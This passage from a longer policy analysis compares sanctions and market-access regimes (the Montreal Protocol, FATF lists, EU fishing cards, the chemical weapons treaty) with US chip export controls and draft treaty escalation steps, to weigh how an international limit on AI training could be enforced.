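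South Korea and Taiwan also had no finished weapon to give up. Many states would be in a similar position when an AI limit took effect, because they have no frontier developers and depend on others for chips. A state that already had a model it considered decisive would have as much to protect as North Korea did in 2017.

Sanctions that fail to change the target can still affect other governments. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a statistical study of states punished for taking part in an armed conflict, which found that similar countries were somewhat less likely to start new conflicts over the next five years. Treaty members might therefore have reason to penalize a violator even if they did not expect it to yield, but they would have to accept the cost for years with little visible return.

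## Regimes that enforce rules through market access

Governments have to form a new sanctions coalition for each dispute, and its members often gradually resume trading with the target. Some international regimes avoid part of this problem by making access to trade or finance depend on compliance from the start. A country that stays outside the regime or breaks its rules loses access under terms already agreed, so the other governments do not have to negotiate a new penalty each time.

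### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Under the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, members cut and later stopped production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol sprays. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each had a reason to leave the cuts to others. Producers could also have moved to a country outside the treaty and exported from there.

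The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties, meaning states that had not joined it. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could keep its trade by proving that it met the treaty's limits. Members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped the idea as impractical because customs officers could not tell by inspecting a circuit board whether it had been cleaned with CFCs.

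In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains that such a ban makes joining more attractive as membership grows. Suppose there are 101 countries of equal size. Staying outside saves a country 20, and its trade with each other country is worth 0.5. To keep the example simple, members trade only with members, and non-parties only with non-parties. If n of the other 100 countries have joined, a country does better to join when

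0.5n > 20 + 0.5(100 − n),

which means when n is above 70. If fewer have joined, membership would cost the country too much trade with outsiders. It is therefore stable for everybody to join or for nobody to, and a treaty has to get past the tipping point in between. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so early members knew they would belong to a large market.

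The ban would fail if trade were worth much less than the forbidden activity. If trade were worth 0.15 per partner, a country that stayed out of a treaty everyone else had joined would lose 15 and save 20.

Every member of the UN eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, though the trade ban was not the only reason. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, partly to protect those exports. China and India held out until richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay developing countries' costs. The United States, a leading producer of CFCs, expected to benefit from cutting them even if no other country did. Its government estimated that acting alone would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

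### CFC-11 and monitoring without inspectors

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own CFC production, and the treaty has no inspectors to check the reports. Reported production of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly in insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) concluded from air samples that someone was probably still making it.

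Samples from remote stations showed that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but only half as fast by 2015–2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had meanwhile grown by 50 per cent, which suggested new emissions in the north. Samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii pointed more specifically to eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn air with more CFC-11 also contained more of two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, and wind records showed that this air had come from there.

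Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate CFC-11 emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, up from 54,000 in 2002–2012. The increase was 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, and changes in the upper atmosphere might explain up to half of it. Old foam in demolished buildings was an unlikely source, because the share of stored CFC-11 that escaped each year would have had to double in 15 years, and emissions had been falling in the United States, which has many buildings with this foam.

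*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. It used data from stations in South Korea and Japan that were close enough to record pollution from particular regions. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected factories and reported closing illegal production sites. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the violation.

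Scientists exposed the violation without entering the country where it took place, but they needed more than five years. They could use the stations' data to trace emissions to provinces but not to factories, and they could not confirm the source of much of the rise because few stations cover other industrial regions. The delay also had lasting effects, because foam and other products made with the illegal CFC-11 added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock that will leak out over the coming decades.

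The trade ban did not apply because China was a member and the other members never formally found it in non-compliance. Publicity and Chinese enforcement seem to have been enough to stop the violations. The violators were private firms saving money by using a cheap chemical, so the government lost little by stopping them. The chemical also left a trace in the air, which an illegal training run would not do.

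### Banks and the money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It relies on reviews called mutual evaluations and on two public lists, because its recommendations are not legally binding and it cannot fine anyone.

Each country is evaluated about every ten years. Experts from other countries and international organisations compare its laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, then visit to see whether the authorities apply them, for instance by making banks find out who really owns an account. The country can comment on the draft before FATF's members discuss it and publish the result. Federici's *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* argues from the cases of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico that these reviews make too little allowance for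 weak domestic institutions. If so, a government that mainly lacks the ability to comply may appear unwilling to do so.

FATF updates its lists three times a year. The grey list is for countries that have serious weaknesses but have promised to correct them under an agreed plan. The black list is for countries that are not cooperating, and FATF calls on other governments to have their banks check business with those countries more closely or restrict it. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries and the black list had only Iran and North Korea. FATF added Myanmar to the black list in 2022. A country leaves the grey list once it has completed its plan and a visiting team has confirmed the changes.

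Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, changed its conduct while on the grey list, but this took more than four years, from June 2018 to October 2022. It had to complete 34 measures, and during that time its courts jailed Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Both governments had demanded action against him for years.

Grey-listing does not itself forbid any transaction. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that banks enforce the rules by treating a listing as a warning about risk and moving money elsewhere, which gives the listed government a reason to change its laws. In her data, bank inflows fell by about 15 per cent after a listing. She also found that FATF's lists had significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

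*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimates the effect of grey-listing on all foreign capital. It uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies, and a statistical method that selects the most relevant of some 2,800 possible control variables. It estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. A country that produces $100 billion a year would therefore lose about $1.9 billion in a quarter. The estimate ranges from 4.8 to 8.2 per cent depending on how many quarters around the listing are included. Grey-listings make up only 0.7 per cent of the observations.

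*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), a newer study from the Inter-American Development Bank, suggests a smaller effect. It estimates that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. The losses were concentrated in emerging economies and those most open to trade. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks had closed relationships that were expensive to rebuild. If the penalty continues after a country complies, a listed government has less reason to reform, although other governments may be more strongly deterred.

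In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) doubt that the lists cause systematic financial harm. In a version published in 2024, they point out that missing data had reduced Morse's sample to ten of the 47 countries listed in the period. When they included all 47, along with 88 countries that FATF never listed, the estimated fall in bank lending shrank to 2 or 3 per cent and could have been due to chance. They argue that banks consult many competing lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so they learn little from FATF's verdict on a whole country.

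Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that governments fear the lists and change their laws to avoid them. If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, the threat works because governments believe in it, and it could weaken once enough governments notice that listed countries suffer little. The new laws may also be less effective in practice than they appear. In experiments by other researchers, banks offered accounts to fictitious customers whose descriptions should have raised suspicion.

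FATF has been more cautious with powerful states. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible rating for identifying the real owners of companies, but the country's overall results were good enough to keep it off the lists. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine asked it to. FATF decides by consensus, and several members had close ties with Russia.

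### Yellow and red cards for fishing nations

The European Union is one of the largest markets for seafood, and since 2010 it has used that position against illegal fishing. Each shipment of sea-caught fish needs a certificate from the country whose flag the vessel flies, confirming that the catch was legal. If a country does not control its fleet, the European Commission can respond in steps:

1. The Commission gives the country a yellow card, a formal warning with a list of problems and usually at least six months to address them. Trade continues.
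2. If the country reforms, the Commission withdraws the warning. If it makes too little progress, the Commission can extend the talks or issue a red card.
3. After a red card, the EU bans imports of fish caught by the country's vessels, and European vessels may not fish in its waters.
4. The EU lifts the ban once the country has corrected the problems.

By the end of 2024, nearly 30 countries and territories had received a yellow card. About half had it lifted after reforms, without facing a ban. Eight later received a red card, and the EU has withdrawn three of those red cards. Thailand, a major seafood exporter, received a yellow card in April 2015. It rewrote its fisheries law, fitted larger vessels with tracking devices and began inspecting them in port, and the Commission lifted the warning in January 2019. Sri Lanka, which had sold the EU about €74 million of fish in 2013, lost access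 in early 2015 and regained it in mid-2016 after similar reforms.

These cases are among the best evidence that graduated sanctions can work between states. The first step does the target little harm and leaves time for reform, and the EU can carry out the second on its own. It is less clear whether illegal catches fell, because illegal fishers don't report what they take and can sell to other markets. Cambodia and the Comoros remained under red cards for years.

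The EU has been slower to act against larger suppliers. China has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet, and its vessels often appear in reports of illegal fishing, but the EU had not given it a card by the end of 2024. European companies buy large amounts of fish processed in China, so a red card would also hurt them.

### Trade limits under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-parties using three lists of chemicals. Members may not send non-parties any chemicals on the first list, which includes nerve agents. Since 2000, the convention has also barred members from trading second-list chemicals with non-parties. One of these, thiodiglycol, is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. The third list covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Members may sell these to non-parties only if the buyer's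 government certifies that they will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be resold.

These limits helped persuade the United States to join. The American chemical industry lobbied for the treaty because it wanted to keep its foreign customers. Before the Senate voted in April 1997, the industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out.

Trade limits did not persuade the few governments that thought they might need chemical weapons, or wanted something in return for giving them up, to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. North Korea has never joined. Egypt has refused to join while Israel stays outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel has signed the chemical convention but not ratified it. Syria joined only in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes in response to a sarin attack near Damascus.

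### Certifying countries' AI rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar regime for AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a government would have to license the development of large models, for example those trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. It would also have to show that it enforced these rules. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer company secrets.

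Certified countries would refuse to import AI-dependent products from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. Aviation already works much the same way. The United States can ban a country's airlines from American airports if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

Leading scientists from China and the West have endorsed the same principle. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing, says that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's rules meet global standards, as judged by an international audit. The rules would have to prevent AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving their regulators. These red lines would be harder to check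 than a FLOP limit, because auditors would have to test how each model behaves. No government has agreed to the proposal.

In the strongest version of the scheme by Trager and colleagues, countries must enforce the rules to stay certified. A certified country that kept buying cheap AI services from an uncertified one would lose its own certification, and with it access to the other members' markets. Ordinary sanctions require governments to coordinate to impose them, but under this scheme governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues admit, however, that if a key market left, others might follow, and the agreement might not survive.

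The import ban would be hard to apply. Inspectors can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but an engineering drawing or a piece of software may show no sign of which AI model helped to make it. The ozone treaty's members gave up on banning circuit boards for the same reason. Online services don't pass through customs, and a company in a certified country could secretly use a foreign model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban on chip exports therefore looks more practical.

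Market access also has little effect on a government that does not plan to sell anything. The proposal covers only civilian AI, and a state that secretly trained a model for its intelligence services would lose no customers unless somebody found out. The procedures are too slow to stop a single training run, since Pakistan and Thailand each took about four years to satisfy their reviewers.

The United States and China would be the hardest countries to pressure into joining, because each makes up a large part of the market that the regime would threaten to close to it. The United States produces about 26 per cent of the world's output and China about 17 per cent. In the earlier example, countries joined once members made up more than 70 per cent of the market. A regime without China could include up to 83 per cent of the market, and one without the United States up to 74 per cent, so either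 regime could still attract the remaining countries. A regime without both would have at most 57 per cent, and other governments would do better to stay outside. Even if every other country joined, the regime could not force the United States or China to join if that country's leaders valued frontier AI more than foreign trade.

Certification would be more useful against countries that might compete for AI companies by offering looser rules. A small state that invited in a laboratory that wanted to escape American or Chinese limits would gain some jobs and tax revenue, but it would risk losing its supply of advanced chips and its customers in certified countries. Those chips and customers would probably be worth more to it than the laboratory.

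## Chip export controls as a sanction already in use

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls (rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it) are the closest there has been to a real test of economic pressure on AI development. But they serve American advantage rather than enforce a shared rule. China never promised to limit its AI, no international body found it in violation, and no change in its conduct would automatically end the controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says it wants to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". The controls provide evidence on how far denying chips can hold back a country's AI, but little on whether the threat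 of denial would make a government obey a treaty.

### How the controls work

A chip needs an export licence if its performance score exceeds 4,800. The US Bureau of Industry and Security calculates the score by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800.

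In 2022 the limit on computing power applied only to chips that also had very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but much the same computing power as the H100, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on computing power per area of silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip with fast memory, which suits inference better than training. A treaty that allowed trade in chips just below a performance limit would encourage chipmakers to do the same.

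The Entity List names foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. The United States put Huawei on it in 2019 and added 140 more organisations in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American machines in Taiwan, so the United States can bar it from making advanced chips for Huawei, even though neither company is American. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security created two more rules of this kind and began to control high-bandwidth memory, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains.

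The Netherlands and Japan make chip-making machines that American firms cannot replace, and both governments tightened their own export rules in 2023. They acted many months after the United States, and Chinese factories used the time to stock up. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to more than a third in 2024. ASML expects it to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

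### Changes since 2025

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The United States requires licences for the H20, which stops sales |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, but China discourages its companies from buying |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal |
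| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China, and BIS restricts remote use of chips abroad |

The H200 has the computing power of an H100 with more and faster memory. The January rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers and required independent testing in the United States, where the chips also incurred a 25 per cent tariff (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). Governments can thus graduate chip controls by limiting the generation or quantity of chips sold, as well as ban sales outright.

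By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Few reached China. In July an American official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October and then stopped, without giving a reason.

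Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand supplied computing power to Chinese customers who could not lawfully buy the chips themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had once advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. BIS now maintains that supplying it to China in this way has been illegal since 2023. Such a change in position can weaken deterrence by leaving companies unsure what the penalties apply to.

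The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). At the chip speed assumed in earlier sections, 750 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 31 days. The rule may hinder frontier training, but it would not stop a run at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

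BIS also began requiring licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister had announced the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Eastland reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines a committee's March 2026 version, which gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and accepted periodic audits as one way to meet it. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that owners who know when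 auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Nvidia has meanwhile said that specialised cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can locate its chips.

Two other measures in the package would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and press allies to restrict chip-making machines further.

### What the controls achieved

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives estimates of China's total that two analysts made separately. One counted chips, including foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.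 The other estimated how much computing Chinese companies need and arrived at about 2.8 million.

Some of the American lead would exist without controls, because American companies have more money to spend. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The controls have had a clearer effect on Chinese production. Huawei can no longer use TSMC and relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer whose best process is older and produces many defective chips (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*). A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits production even more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and that with Chinese memory alone its output could stay around 1 per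 cent of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, generously assumes that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, but still estimates that they will provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The unsigned dashboard *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index 2026 as showing a gap of only 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' best models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. But test scores can understate the gap if the tests are too easy to separate the best models.

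Chinese models may lag behind American ones because of a shortage of chips, but also because their developers have less money or experience. A small lag does not prove that the controls failed either, because Chinese developers can read published research, train on American models' answers, and use smuggled or rented chips. Developers' choices are more direct evidence that foreign chips matter to them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) identified only two models developed exclusively in China by 2025 that were trained on Chinese chips. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese company Tencent, said the rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

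### How many chips smugglers moved

BIS licenses a sale but has no routine way to see where the chip goes afterwards. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, points out that investigators in recent cases worked from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business. Prosecutors accuse the owner of using false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million along similar routes.

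Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. It combines two methods:

- One starts from known cases of chips that left legal supply chains. Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts discount these for false claims and failed deliveries, then scale the result up for cases that nobody detected. This gives a median of about 530,000.
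- The other starts from the black market in China. The analysts multiply the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the chips each sold in a year (anywhere from 204 to 12,000), and add an allowance for buyers who avoid the market. This gives about 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of smuggling, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, total smuggling would be 520,000 at a detection rate of a quarter, 1.3 million at a tenth, and about 160,000 at four-fifths.

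Two cases make up most of the known volume. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, while Nvidia's checks of its data centres found about 86,000. Nuclear inspectors compare records with stock in the same way. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since the chips might be in storage or at another site, but a treaty inspectorate would have to investigate the gap.

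Other estimates are lower. CNAS (2025) gives a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used part of the same model. Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

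Smuggling on this scale leaves the United States with a large lead, so it may be tolerable for a policy that aims to stay ahead, but not for a treaty that bans any run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate would supply 290 clusters of a thousand H100-equivalents, each large enough for such a run. *How to Catch a GPU* reaches a milder conclusion about a future regime that tracks every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten expect acquiring chips outside the agreement to become easier as the amount needed for a violation falls, but they see no amount at which transfer controls break down altogether.

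### Chips for Russian weapons

Russia has still obtained chips since it invaded Ukraine, even though the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the American restrictions. Traders rerouted the chips through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods used in weapons were only about 10 per cent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion, though the detours raised their price.

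A missile may need only a few dozen ordinary chips. Many of these chips also go into household appliances, and distributors around the world have millions for sale. Smuggling enough AI chips for frontier training is harder, and losing a shipment is a bigger setback. But AI chips are valuable for their size, and Epoch AI notes that they may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On a $30,000 chip, that markup would give a smuggler $15,000 to $30,000 before expenses. The comparison suggests that export controls raise costs and limit scale for both kinds of chip but don't keep out small quantities.

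### Retaliation and lobbying

China responded to the controls by restricting its own exports of raw materials. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after BIS announced new chip rules. China also processes around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machinery. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require licences for seven of them, and some foreign car makers had to stop production lines.

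In October 2025 China went further and claimed the right to license foreign-made products that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with foreign-made chips that use American technology. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended its October measures for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. The United States had given up part of a sanction because of the Chinese threat. After the American rule of November 2026, China's commerce ministry again promised countermeasures, without naming them (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

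The controls also cost American companies sales. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 after the licence requirement for the H20. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that total revenue would not fall, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If Kress is right, a chip supplier can enforce a penalty without losing revenue while demand exceeds supply, but would resist it more when sales were slow.

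Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia through most of this period, argued that to "concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, against a bill that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. Officials can relax enforcement too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Under a treaty, the governments hosting the suppliers would face similar pressure.

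### Time bought or substitution

Supporters argue that the controls have delayed China's AI development. China has the engineers, electricity and demand to build far larger AI data centres, but lacks the chips. The best evidence of this shortage is Huawei's low chip output and the willingness of Chinese companies to pay smugglers' prices or rent chips abroad.

Critics reply that the controls sped up China's shift to domestic chips by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips they had avoided. China opened a third state investment fund for its chip industry in 2024, with about $47 billion, and Huawei later became the country's main source of AI computing power. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory only one generation behind the leaders, a more optimistic view of Chinese production than Epoch AI's. By late 2026 China was also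 refusing chips that the United States was willing to sell.

But China had sought self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of this investment. The think tank IFP argues that China would reserve part of its market for Huawei even if American chips were freely available, in which case selling them would do little to hold Huawei back. China's treatment of the H200 fits that argument.

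The two readings are compatible because they concern different periods. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory can hold down Chinese chip output for several years while the incentive they create helps domestic suppliers catch up. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease through 2030 and the weaker performance of each Chinese chip to become the main limit.

If the controls mainly delay a country's AI development, denying chips is a useful penalty because it physically restrains a violator even if its government doesn't change its mind. The penalty would then work best early, before the violator has accumulated chips. If the controls mainly encourage countries to find substitutes, each use makes the next one weaker, and the substitutes would also make chips harder to track.

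Denying a country new chips also sets it back less if other countries have stopped adding computing power. Suppose a country with 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power gets no new chips. If the other countries' stock grows 2.5 times a year, roughly the recent growth rate of chip sales in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the country's share falls below 2 per cent after two years. Under a treaty that froze everybody's stock, its share would stay at 10 per cent, apart from chips that wore out. Much of the American controls' effect therefore comes from growth that an AI limit might restrict.

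### Deterring with a penalty already in force

A threatened sanction deters only if it would leave the violator worse off. If China cannot buy advanced chips whether or not it keeps a treaty, threatening to withhold them adds nothing to the penalty S in the inspection model. Suppose a violation is worth 100 to a government, access to chips is worth 60, and the other penalties total 50. With the controls permanently in force, the detection probability needed to deter a violation is 0.67, as in that model's first example. If members get access to chips under the treaty and lose it when they violate the treaty, S rises to 110 and the necessary probability falls to 0.48.

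Because the controls are already in place, the United States would have to relax them for a compliant China before it could threaten to restore them. China could then use the chips it bought for training that the treaty forbade. The 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 are enough for about 880 clusters of 1,000 chips each. Sales would be safer if every chip went to a monitored data centre and deliveries came in small batches, so that China always had future supplies to lose.

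China would also have to value the offer and believe it. The United States stopped H20 sales, allowed them, and then permitted a better chip, all within a year, for reasons that had little to do with Chinese AI policy. After seeing this, China may prefer weaker domestic chips to a supply it cannot count on, and the more it invests in them, the less the offer is worth. The value of access in the example would then fall from 60 towards zero.

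Export controls remain a threat to countries that still receive American chips. Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states have built data centres around these chips and have no comparable domestic supplier if they lose access to the next generation. Malaysia's new disclosure rules may be an early example of a response to this pressure, though the government also had its own reasons to want to know how much electricity its data centres use.

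## Proposed steps of escalation for AI violations, and their timing

The United States tightened and loosened its chip controls without telling China in advance what would trigger the next step. Among proposed AI agreements meant to set out such steps beforehand, two are the most detailed. The United States and China would jointly run the first, a draft that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. Middle powers would start the second without either country.

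### The MIRI draft

The mildest step is self-correction. A government that discovers a training run on its territory that exceeds the limits must halt it and report it to the treaty's technical body, and the run may resume only with that body's approval. The draft sets no penalty for a run reported this way, so an honest government has a reason to come forward.

If another member complains first and the Executive Council finds a violation, the Council has four main options. It can require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". The draft does not match these options to particular offences or require the Council to try them in order. A government therefore cannot tell in advance what penalty a first offence would bring, which weakens one of the main advantages of graduated sanctions.

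Protective actions include sabotaging AI development through cyberattacks, seizing chips, and disabling or destroying hardware by military force. Any member may take them on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. Except in emergencies, members should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and may not aim at conquest or regime change. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

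The trigger is broader than it looks, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. A company's run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, twice the limit, could therefore meet the trigger. The requirement of proportionality would then be the only safeguard against an attack on a data centre over a modest breach.

The draft lists conditions for ending protective actions, but none for ending ordinary sanctions such as trade bans. A protective action must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, once the state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips concerned, or once the attacker decides that the threat has passed. This is a serious gap because the success of past sanctions depended heavily on believable promises of relief.

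An earlier version, *Article XII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required the Council to report its review of each protective action to a Conference of the Parties. The November draft dropped this requirement, so the smaller members lost their only formal role in judging the use of force.

States that stay outside the agreement face restrictions without having broken any promise. Members normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. Other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in ordinary smartphones, need authorisation. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop non-parties from renting AI chips or using AI models over the internet. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could be effective without worldwide membership.

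### The middle-power proposal

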